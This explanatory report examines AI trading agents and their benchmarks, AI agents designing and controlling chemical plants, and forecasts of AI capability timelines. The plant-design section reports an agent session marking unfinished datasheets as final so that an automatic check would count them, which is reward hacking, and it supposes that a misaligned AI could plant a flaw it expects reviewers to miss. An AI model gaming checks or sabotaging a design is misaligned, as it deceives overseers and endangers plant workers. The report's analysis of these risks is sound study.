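| Alpha Arena, next season, ThinkAdvisor | 8 models in 4 contests, two weeks | Starting balance | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third of the total gone |
| FINSABER, Li and colleagues | 2 agent systems, randomly chosen US shares, 2004 to 2024, after commission | Buying and holding: +6.7% a year | +4.5% and −0.1% a year |
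| Fayaz and colleagues | 200 agents, pretend money, 1 to 9 October 2026 | S&P 500 fund: +1.86% | +0.62%; 35 of 200 beat the fund |
| Wang | 91 runs of 6 models in 2020, 2022 and 2026, after costs | Market and common investment styles | −2.3% a year on average; no run significantly better |

All 21 models in LiveTradeBench gained on shares, which suggests a rising market rather than skilled trading. GPT-4.1 had the best result on shares but lost about a third of its money on Polymarket. In StockBench, eight of the 13 models beat the simple strategy, although according to its summary most models struggle to do so. Their lead was at most 2.1 percentage points, whereas in Wang's study two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 points apart on average.

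Wang's test covers a rally, a long fall and a crash. For each run, he worked out how much of the return came from holding shares in general and how much from favouring certain styles, such as small companies or recent winners. The remainder, called alpha, is the best available measure of skill. Average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an error range of −4.7% to 0.1%. When Wang replaced each share an agent traded with a random one from the same industry, the random choices did about as well.

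The agents also handled the 2020 crash badly. On average they held 69% of their portfolios in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple program that followed price trends made more money than every agent in both 2020 and 2026.

Agents that traded actively preferred companies with good news, but hiding the headlines from them hardly changed their returns. A paper distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, described in the Hindustan Times article, found a similar preference in models asked for an investment strategy. They recommended expensive shares and companies with heavy media coverage, and did no better than simple index investing.

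Wang's models were small to mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better. Fayaz and colleagues used much stronger ones, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but for only seven trading days. Their 200 agents made $124,340 in total. They earned $125,396 from holding an S&P 500 fund and lost a small amount on the investments they picked themselves, where gains on energy companies nearly offset losses on chip makers.

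Some results are better. *When Agents Trade* (2025), another live test, found that agents often beat buying and holding, though no model or agent system was consistently the best on every asset. One system gained almost 40% on the cryptocurrency ether in one set-up but lost money on bitcoin. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests of the second Alpha Arena season. The other seven models had only two profitable results between them. In one contest, Grok made 158 trades while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

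Intelligent Alpha reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. However, a good earnings forecast makes money only if other investors haven't already traded on the same conclusion.

Barton and colleagues studied the largest group of agents trading real money. For three weeks in early 2026, 3,505 users funded agents that traded joke cryptocurrencies, and 16.2% of these accounts ended in profit. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, which would have caused many human traders to lose money too. In the later fleet, which traded mostly pretend money, 15% of the active agents were in profit over a week, compared with 53% of small human traders on the same exchange.

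### Why tests on past prices flatter AI

The usual way to test a strategy is a backtest, which replays old prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned. This is difficult to do fairly with a language model, because its training text may include what happened next. In a test that covers March 2020, for example, the model may have been trained on reports that markets crashed and then recovered.

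Wang measured this knowledge directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and their actual ranking was 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For dates after its training, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites evidence that models can recall past S&P 500 prices exactly.

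An agent that remembers past markets from its training can look skilled. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested agents just before companies announced their earnings. An agent built on Google's Gemini earned 0.33% per announcement when it saw the company's name and the date fell before the end of its training. For announcements after its training ended, it lost 0.26%. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes another paper, "Profit Mirage", in which the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended.

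A backtest can also match news with the wrong prices. For example, a company might publish good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the stock market closes. If the backtest files the news under that date, the agent can buy at that day's closing price, which was set before the news came out. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade with this mistake and lost 0.07% without it.

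Testers can hide company names and dates, but a model may still recognise an event. They can test only on the months after training, which are few, or trade live, which is slow. Li and colleagues used old data that the models may have known, and included companies that later failed, which many earlier tests had left out. For one of the two agent systems that Li and colleagues tested, an earlier paper had reported a 62% gain on Tesla over six months. When Li and colleagues repeated that test with two versions of GPT-4o, the system gained 5% with one and 20% with the other. Any memory of the data should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results over the full 20 years more striking.

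### How long it takes to prove skill

Even a perfectly fair test needs a long time, because luck dominates returns over short periods. Suppose an AI manager beats its index by 5 percentage points in an average year, and that its lead typically varies by 10 points from year to year. Dividing 5 by 10 gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. (The usual Sharpe ratio measures returns above a safe investment such as Treasury bills, but the index is the better yardstick for an owner who could simply buy the index.)

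The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. After T years it is 10/√T points. The t-statistic divides the average lead by this uncertainty, so here it is 5 ÷ (10/√T), or 0.5 × √T. In general:

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which a manager with no skill would reach by luck about once in 44 attempts. Reaching 2 takes (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)² years. After that long, a skilled manager still has only an even chance of having reached it, because bad luck can hide skill. Raising that chance to about five in six takes (3 ÷ Sharpe ratio)² years.

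| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of reaching t = 2 | Years for a five-in-six chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 36 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2¼ |

Checking the returns every day does not help, because the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller by just enough to cancel the gain from having more observations. The formula implies that after one year the Sharpe ratio is uncertain by about 2 in each direction, a range of 3.9, which matches the median range Wang found among the 26 records he examined.

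Poesis will have about five months of results when it opens to clients. Even if its agents had an excellent true Sharpe ratio of 1, the expected t-statistic would be about 0.65, too low to distinguish skill from luck. Large gains don't make up for a short record either. Situational Awareness, a human-run hedge fund that invests in AI companies, gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and then lost 65% in the next three months, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*.

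Having many AI traders makes it harder to tell skill from luck. If 1,000 people let agents with no skill trade for them, about 23 will have a t-statistic above 2 by luck, and those people are the most likely to recommend their agents to friends.

The same arithmetic applies to human managers, and most actively managed funds lag the market, but a person can build a record over a career. AI companies replace their models within months, so a 16-year record would mostly belong to models no longer in use. Markets also change. Li and colleagues point to pairs trading, a strategy that bets that the prices of two similar shares will move back together after diverging, which became less profitable over 48 years of data.

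An agent can be judged sooner on its individual decisions than on its yearly returns. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales, enough to rule out a large advantage in the week after each trade. This method works for agents that trade often, but Poesis's clients would learn much less from it, because the company's agents plan to hold shares for three years.

An owner who wants an AI manager therefore has to trust it long before its record is long enough to show whether it invests well. It is easier to test whether the AI follows instructions. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% in cash in uncertain markets, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks in all six comparisons, by about 30 percentage points on average. Wang recommends that people supply the investment idea and let agents carry it out. But Barton and colleagues found that written strategies routinely overrode users' settings for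 how often to trade, so an agent may not follow an instruction that conflicts with another.

### Why success limits itself

A manager who finds a profitable strategy has reasons to keep it secret. ThinkAdvisor quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, who expects working AI strategies to stay secret for some time. If he is right, public contests understate, by an unknown amount, what the best private systems can do.

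Other investors copy visible success. *The “OpenAI Effect” and the Rise of AI-Native Hedge Funds* describes how shares in the computing company Nebius rose about 10% after Situational Awareness disclosed a stake. Such a rise helps a fund that has finished buying, but makes further purchases more expensive. AI managers may also buy the same shares without coordinating. All 50 of the Opus agents that Fayaz and colleagues tested bought the chip maker TSMC, including ten that could not communicate with the others. If thousands of owners hire the same model, its copies will compete for the same bargains and may later try to sell them all at once.

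Size is the other limit. Buying a lot of something pushes up its price, so even an excellent forecaster can't simply repeat with $100 billion what worked with $10 million. Wang's test estimates this extra cost as the share's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of a normal day's trading. If a share typically moves 2% a day, $100 million of it changes hands daily, and an AI correctly expects it to rise 1%, an order for $1 million costs an extra 0.2%. An order for $25 million costs an extra 1%, which wipes out the whole gain. The most profitable order is about $11 million, and it earns only about $37,000 before the cost of selling.

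### Power without beating the market

These limits apply to trading profits, not to the influence that comes with ownership. Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers, so an AI that managed 5% of every large American company would have a say in all of them. An AI that bought bonds would help decide which companies could borrow and at what interest rate. It could also fund new companies. Situational Awareness held a stake in Anthropic and backed the chip startup MatX, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*.

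None of this requires skill at picking shares. A fund that matches the index has the same votes per share as one that beats it, and an owner may choose an average AI manager because it is cheap. So the weak results of AI traders are a poor reason to expect that AI will never control much capital.

Owners and lenders can still take that control away. Situational Awareness had borrowed to increase its bets, and when AI shares fell in July 2026 it had to sell most of its publicly traded shares, many of them to the rival firm Citadel. An AI manager that borrowed nothing, and whose clients rarely moved their money, would face much less pressure to sell.

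## AI as the designer of a chemical plant

Questions about plant design more often have a right answer than questions about running a company or a fund. For example, any mass that enters a plant must leave it or stay inside. As of late 2026, AI agents can turn a short brief into a preliminary design for a well-known process in little more than a day, for a few hundred dollars. However, automatic checks on such designs still miss faults that could kill people, and fully testing a design means building the plant and running it for decades.

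### From an idea to a running plant

Engineers usually work through nine stages.

| Stage | What engineers produce | Who checks what |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the process | A route from raw materials to product, with a rough cost | Chemists confirm the reaction in the laboratory; managers decide whether the product would pay |
| Flowsheet | A diagram of the main steps and the streams between them | Senior process engineers look for simpler, cheaper or safer arrangements |
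| Simulation | The flow, temperature and energy of every stream | Process engineers check that mass and energy balance, and compare the results with laboratory or pilot-plant data |
| Equipment sizing | Dimensions and materials of vessels, pumps and pipes | Mechanical engineers and suppliers redo the calculations |
| Control | Sensors, valves, alarms and automatic shutdowns | Control engineers test the logic; safety specialists check the shutdowns separately |
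| Hazard review | A list of what could go wrong and what would stop it | A team of engineers and operators works through the drawings under a chair |
| Detailed drawings | Every pipe, instrument and foundation | Engineers in each discipline check and sign |
| Construction | The plant | Inspectors examine welds and pressure-test pipes and vessels |
| Start-up | The first product | Operators test alarms and shutdowns, often with water first, before they let in the real chemicals |

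The stages overlap, and engineers return to earlier ones when later work requires changes. A hazard review may show that a vessel needs a larger relief valve (which opens automatically when the pressure gets too high), and that changes the sizing, the drawings and the cost. During the first few stages, a correction takes some hours at a computer. Once construction starts, a correction can require cutting steel, and the owner of a large plant may already have committed hundreds of millions of dollars.

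### Choosing the process and drawing the flowsheet

According to *Context is all you need* (Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues, 2026), engineers have traditionally sketched a flowsheet from experience and rules of thumb, simulated it, and refined it until it worked. Software has long been able to find good temperatures and flows for a fixed flowsheet. Finding the best arrangement of equipment is much harder, because there are so many possible combinations.

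One approach is reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error which moves lead to good designs. The agent adds, removes or rearranges a piece of equipment, and a simulator calculates how well the new flowsheet performs. *Enhanced Reinforcement Learning-based Process Synthesis via Quantum Computing* (2026) explains that the agent does not need a complete list of possible flowsheets in advance. But people still have to define the equipment and moves it can choose from, and *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) adds that the result is usually an arrangement of equipment, not a simulation that engineers can run. According to Schäfer and colleagues, these agents have so far worked only with simplified models, and nobody has shown that they can handle mixtures unlike those they trained on.

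Language models start with broad knowledge of chemical engineering. Schäfer's team at the chemical company BASF tested two agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. One planned the process, and the other wrote the plan in the language of BASF's own simulator, ran it, and corrected its errors. The team labelled the chemicals A, B, C and so on to keep the planner from recalling a published design.

The agents solved four fairly standard problems, three of them involving mixtures that a single ordinary distillation column cannot separate completely. The planner's rough calculations agreed well with the full simulations. In one case, though, its first design circulated a very large amount of an added liquid that helps the separation. The agents produced a version that would probably use over 60% less energy, but only after the researchers asked for lower running costs.

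The planner had chosen benzene, which causes cancer, as the added liquid because it gave a cleaner separation than the other candidate. The names were hidden, so the agent could not have known that the liquid was carcinogenic, and the choice is weak evidence about its judgement. But a designer can do well on every criterion it is given and still pick something that a safety engineer would question at once.

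The agents failed on two harder problems. In one, the planner repeatedly abandoned a workable plan for one that could not work, and it never proposed the solution other researchers had published. In the other, the researchers hinted that the planner should recycle one of the pure components, but it recycled the wrong one and then proposed a physically impossible separation. Both problems are harder than most in the research literature, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

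### Simulating the plant

A simulation is harder to build than a diagram because every choice has to fit the others. The engineer has to choose equations that describe how each mixture behaves, set exactly the right number of flows and temperatures, and find a starting guess from which the software can reach a solution. One wrong connection can stop the model from running.

*CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits this work among seven AI roles, such as reading the request, connecting the equipment and setting the operating conditions. Ordinary software checks each result before the next role can use it. The system reached a solved simulation for 91.5% of 82 test requests. When the researchers put one general model in every role, the success rate was 55% with GPT-5 mini, 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their own system had an advantage, because they had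 trained three of its roles on other cases from the same collection. None of the general models was among the strongest of 2026.

A simulation that runs may still describe the wrong plant. Zhang and colleagues also compared how their system connected the pieces of equipment with a reference model for each request. The system scored 0.78 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the differences may be acceptable alternatives, but an engineer has to check each one. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026), an agent operated the commercial simulator AVEVA by following plain-language instructions. It oversimplified and made calculation errors, so the researchers concluded that experts still had to supervise it.

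Software companies are already adding AI to their products despite these problems. Emerson has added an AI assistant to Aspen HYSYS, a widely used simulator, to help engineers whose models will not solve, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*.

### A whole design for $224

Agents have recently gone much further than single design stages. In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), they designed a plant near Rotterdam that would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day. Schweidtmann, a chemical engineer at Delft University of Technology, kept all the design files in one shared folder. Claude Opus 5.5 did the design work, and separate sessions of the same model reviewed it. Conventional programs did the calculations, and software checked the files against 466 rules, such as that every pump on a drawing must also appear in the equipment list.

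The agents spent 40 minutes on the concept and about 27 hours on the engineering. They produced a working simulation, 14 sheets of piping drawings, a three-dimensional layout, equipment datasheets, a hazard study and relief-valve calculations. The design sessions cost $224 in model fees, not counting the session that coordinated them or Schweidtmann's time. He intervened eight times, including writing the brief. The agents estimated that the plant would make ammonia for €688 a tonne, compared with an assumed €439 for imports, so by their own figures an owner would not build it.

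The design's energy use was close to published figures for good plants, which suggests it is plausible in normal operation. No independent engineer has reviewed it, though, and the required capacity was still missing for three of its eight relief valves. The AI reviewers recorded 93 problems, two of them serious, and sent work back 13 times. One problem they noticed was that nobody had considered what would happen if a tube burst in heat exchangers with very different pressures on the two sides. Eight sessions stopped and reported a problem when they could not meet a requirement, as the brief asked. Another session marked unfinished datasheets as final so that an automatic check would count them, a small case of reward hacking that a reviewer caught.

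Schweidtmann then tested the rules by planting faults in the files. The software caught all 19 faults that he had written with the rules in mind, but identified only four of the 12 that a separate AI session wrote without seeing the rules. When a relief valve was set to open above its vessel's design pressure, the software detected that a file had changed but not what was wrong. It reported nothing when a valve was altered to open on failure.

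An unattended agent also had to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. In 49 minutes, for $8.55, it updated 128 of the 161 files the change was expected to affect, and the rules found no errors. But it had not enlarged any pipes or vessels, and 36 pipes would have carried fluid faster than their design allowed. No rule compared the flow in a pipe with its width. The agent said so in its report and warned that it would not trust its own cost estimate, but an owner who read only "0 errors" would have thought the larger plant was ready.

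### Hazard reviews and drawings

The usual hazard review is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow were too high, too low or absent, or if the temperature or pressure rose. For each deviation, it records the cause, the consequence, the existing safeguards and any further action. Owners must complete a HAZOP before a plant starts and update it every few years, according to *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026).

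A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is slow and repetitive, which makes it tempting to automate. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping drawing and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios they described were valid. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old by now, but the gap between the two scores is a reason not to judge any AI review by how professional it looks.

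Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures, such as telling an operator to check something. Procedures are usually weaker than equipment because a tired operator can forget them. The energy company Equinor has built a tool that simulates equipment failures before it fills in the worksheet, which should make the entries more valid. Equinor's *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation* describes the result as preparation for a human team led by a chair, not as an automatic approval.

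Piping and instrumentation drawings show every pipe, valve and sensor, and engineers refer to them for as long as the plant exists. According to earlier work cited in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026), language models that read these drawings without other checks produce inconsistent or physically impossible results. AI is getting better at drawing parts in three dimensions, and it is becoming very cheap. Business Today reports that SKY-001, a model from Skyfall AI, scored 79.7% on one design task in the company's own tests, against 79.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Each attempt cost half a cent, compared with 75 cents for GPT-6 Astra. The score is the volume that the generated and intended shapes share, divided by the total volume they cover together. A score near 80% is good enough for a first sketch, but the part might not bolt to the pipe next to it.

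The design studies by Schweidtmann, Zhang and Schäfer all end with computer files. People still have to buy the steel, inspect the welds and check the finished plant against the drawings, and in doing so they find many of the mistakes that a file cannot show.

### AI at the controls of running plants

AI has been used more to run chemical plants than to design them. Conventional controllers have adjusted valves automatically for decades, but operators take over when conditions change in ways the controllers handle badly.

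In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let an AI control a distillation column for 35 days at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand, partly because rain and snow could upset it. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the AI kept the product within its specifications and made good use of waste heat, while people only monitored it. Yokogawa's headline said that AI had controlled "a chemical plant", although the AI controlled only one column.

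The preparation took much longer than the trial. The AI, a reinforcement learning system rather than a language model, learned on a simulator that Yokogawa had built from the plant's design data. Engineers compared its decisions with past records and then with live data, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed. The plant's existing interlocks, which block dangerous actions automatically, stayed in place throughout. According to Yokogawa (2023), ENEOS Materials, which used to be JSR's elastomers (synthetic rubber) business, formally adopted the system at the plant after the AI had controlled a column there for almost a year.

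Yokogawa has since installed several cooperating AI agents at a Saudi gas plant owned by the oil company Aramco, where they control the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity, though the evaluation was still under way.

Other companies give AI less authority. The German chemical company Evonik uses models that recommend operating conditions, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* (Chemical Processing) reports that daily steam use in one process fell by 6% on average after the company introduced the system. At a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi, Honeywell has demonstrated AI agents that act on operators' behalf when something goes wrong, though so far only as a proof of concept (*Honeywell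 introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026).

Handling faults is harder than steady control because the agent has to work out what has broken. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested language-model agents on a simulated plant with 20 combinations of faults, such as failed pumps and lost cooling. Without agents, 18 of the 20 combinations ended in a plant stop. With agents using three of the four models, and some form of check on each proposed action, five to eight did. In four scenarios where the plant lost cooling in its condenser, no single action the researchers tried saved production.

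The type of check made a large difference for the fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. With no check, 13 scenarios ended in a stop. Fixed rules that tested whether the agent had the evidence and the authority for its action cut this to 7. When a second call to the same model judged the actions instead, the number rose to 15. The increase of two could be chance, but the AI judge did not reduce the number of stops.

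None of these agents could override the simulated plant's 11 automatic safety functions, so a bad decision reduced production but did not cause a disaster. Yokogawa also kept the safety interlocks at JSR. But an AI that designs a plant may decide how the interlocks themselves work.

### Why a plant is harder to test than a program

Schweidtmann hopes that agents will speed up chemical engineering as they have sped up programming. Programmers can let an agent write code because automated tests run within minutes, and they can often withdraw a faulty version the same day. But a chemical plant gets its first full test at start-up, after the owner has spent most of the money. A successful start-up mainly shows that the plant works in normal conditions, so a mistake in the design of a relief valve could go unnoticed until the valve has to open, perhaps 20 years later.

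Feedback on accidents is slower still. Taylor (2025), in *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models*, followed up 105 plants that had undergone risk analysis over a period of 36 years and found 82 major accidents. That is one major accident per plant every 46 years if every plant ran for the full 36 years, and somewhat more often if some ran for less time. An engineer could retire before learning that an early design was dangerous, and if an AI had made the design, its developer would have replaced that model many times by then.

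Taylor's figures also show that human reviews are far from perfect, since these plants had all been reviewed. But they don't make it easier to train or test an AI. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* notes that data on real plant failures are sparse and hard to get, so an AI has few examples to learn from. Simulations can fill some of the gap, but only with failures that somebody has thought of.

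### Flixborough and Bhopal

Two disasters show how a plant can pass through years of normal operation while its defences are failing.

In March 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, found a crack in one of six connected reactors. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that had two bends and a flexible joint at each end. Its designers drew it full size in chalk on the workshop floor. They checked that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that width could take the pressure, but nobody calculated how the pressure would push on the bends. The plant had no works engineer at the time, and no one on site had the training to see the problem. The pipe held for two months, then gave way on 1 June, releasing a cloud of flammable vapour that exploded and killed 28 people.

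The official inquiry found that the original plant had been well designed. A quick modification destroyed it, having skipped the checks that the rest of the plant had gone through. Schweidtmann's capacity test is uncomfortably similar. An agent changed a plant and the change passed its checks, but they did not cover what mattered, although in this case the agent pointed out the problem itself.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank of highly toxic liquid at a plant in Bhopal, India, and started a reaction that drove the contents out as gas. How the water got in is still disputed. None of the plant's several safeguards stopped the release. Managers had shut down the tank's cooling system months earlier. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, could not handle that much. The flare, which burns gas off, was out of use because part of its pipe was missing. The water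 sprays did not reach high enough.

These four defences were meant to be separate, but the same management had let them all decline, so none was available when needed.

### What happens when safeguards share a flaw

Safety engineers call each independent safeguard a protection layer, and they estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying. Suppose that a reactor's cooling pump fails once in ten years, a rate of 0.1 a year. Three layers stand between that failure and an explosion. An operator who hears an alarm fails to act in time with probability 0.1. An automatic shutdown fails with probability 0.01, and so does a relief valve. An explosion requires all of them to fail:

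0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year, or one accident per million years

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Now suppose that a single design flaw, with probability 0.001, disables all three. The designer may have underestimated how much heat the reaction gives off, for example. The alarm then sounds too late, the shutdown acts too late, and the relief valve is too small. When the pump fails, either the flaw is present and nothing works, or it is absent and the layers work as before:

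0.1 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.0001 a year, or one accident per 10,000 years

The average risk has risen about a hundredfold because of a flaw in one design in 1,000. The other 999 plants would be as safe as the first calculation suggests, while the flawed one would explode the first time its pump failed, on average within ten years. The paperwork would describe all of them as equally safe.

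| Probability of a flaw that disables every layer | Average rate of accidents |
|---|---|
| 0 | One per 1,000,000 years |
| 0.00001 | One per 500,000 years |
| 0.0001 | One per 91,000 years |
| 0.001 | One per 9,900 years |

Adding one safeguard that rests on different assumptions reduces risk more than adding any number that share the same assumptions. If the designer adds a fourth layer that fails with probability 0.01 but has the same flaw, the accident rate stays at about one per 10,000 years. If the flaw does not affect the fourth layer, the rate falls to about one per 990,000 years, almost back to its original level.

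The main risk in letting one AI design both a process and its safeguards is that both may rest on the same wrong assumption. Human teams can share a wrong assumption too, since they often work from one simulation. But the supplier who sizes the relief valve, the control engineer and the operator in the hazard review bring different experience, and any of them may ask why a number looks odd. Schweidtmann's agents had much less variety, and he says his reviewers were not independent because they were the same model as the designers. When the recommended method for predicting how some mixtures behave could not run in their simulation, the agents recorded the problem and used another, which nobody had tested for most of the plant's mixtures. Any errors in that method would carry over into later calculations that relied on it.

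Review reduces the risk only to the extent that it catches the flaw. If it misses eight flaws out of 12, as Schweidtmann's rules did when tested on faults written without sight of the rules, the accident rate falls only from one per 9,900 years to one per 15,000. A review would have to catch 99 flaws in 100 to cut the probability of a shared flaw from 0.001 to 0.00001. Engineers will not be able to tell from experience whether an AI is that reliable. Even to be 95% confident that fewer than one design in 1,000 has such a flaw, they would need to examine about 3,000 designs, thoroughly enough to find any flaw, and find none.

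The calculation also depends on the flaw being accidental. A misaligned AI that wanted a plant to fail could choose a flaw that it expected the reviewers to miss, which would make the 0.001 figure invalid.

Owners can avoid this and still have an AI draft the process if a separate team designs the shutdown system and relief valves from its own laboratory data and calculations rather than the AI's simulation. That team's work costs more than $224, but it is a small part of the price of a plant, and the money saved on drafting can help pay for it.

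## Forecasts of when AI could do these jobs

Forecasts of when AI could run a company, manage a fund or design a plant range from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they also put dates on different events. AI may be able to do a job years before most firms use it for that job, and firms may use it for years before anyone lets it act without approval.

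The events need not happen in that order. Yokogawa's AI had to control a distillation column for almost a year before the plant formally adopted it, but Ai Funds gave an agent full authority over an exchange-traded fund long before anyone could know whether it invests well. Nearly all published forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, but readers often take them as forecasts of when people will lose their jobs or their control over decisions.

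### What experts expect

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey, which 352 researchers answered, 21% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey.

Each survey round asked the question in two ways. One asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveyors told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

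| Survey round | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, yet the 2023 answers are about 70 years apart. The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think about the hardest cases. The answers also changed between rounds a year apart, by 13 years in one column and 48 in the other. Because the forecasts vary so much with wording and from year to year, an owner cannot use them to judge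 whether to expect an AI manager in 2040 or 2080.

The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives similar dates for a narrower goal. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests). According to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the great majority of its first-year forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

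The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional better than 90% of colleagues in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

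2050 is the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving, if it arrives at all. Multiplying that even chance by the 80% chance that AGI ever arrives gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of different people's answers.

The definition also lets the AI fail at a tenth of each job's tasks. For a chief executive, that tenth could include decisions about mergers and factory closures, which are much of the reason for having a chief executive. The panellists were predicting what the panel will eventually agree on, which is slightly different from predicting what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute has revised an earlier LEAP report after readers found an error involving this type of question.

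### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

Other forecasters extend a measured trend instead of collecting opinions. The trend they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents attempt each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

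GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long the AI spends on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Horizons have grown faster than informed people expected. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. LEAP's experts expected the best horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

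Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the main result, which is that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

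The arithmetic of extrapolation is short. If the horizon is H hours today and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. Setting this equal to a target of T hours gives:

m = d × log₂(T / H)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so an AI with a 16-hour horizon needs log₂(2,000 / 16), or about 7, doublings to reach tasks that would take a person a year. That takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, or 49 months if it doubles every 7 months, which is METR's 2025 estimate of the long-run trend. Starting from a 40-hour horizon would shorten both times.

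The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would start from much shorter tasks. From the companies' data on how their staff use AI, he estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to reach 2,000 hours | Months if it doubles every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
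|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 25 | 28 | 49 |
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, late 2026) | 5.6 | 20 | 23 | 40 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's internal work, at 80% success) | 12.9 | 46 | 51 | 90 |

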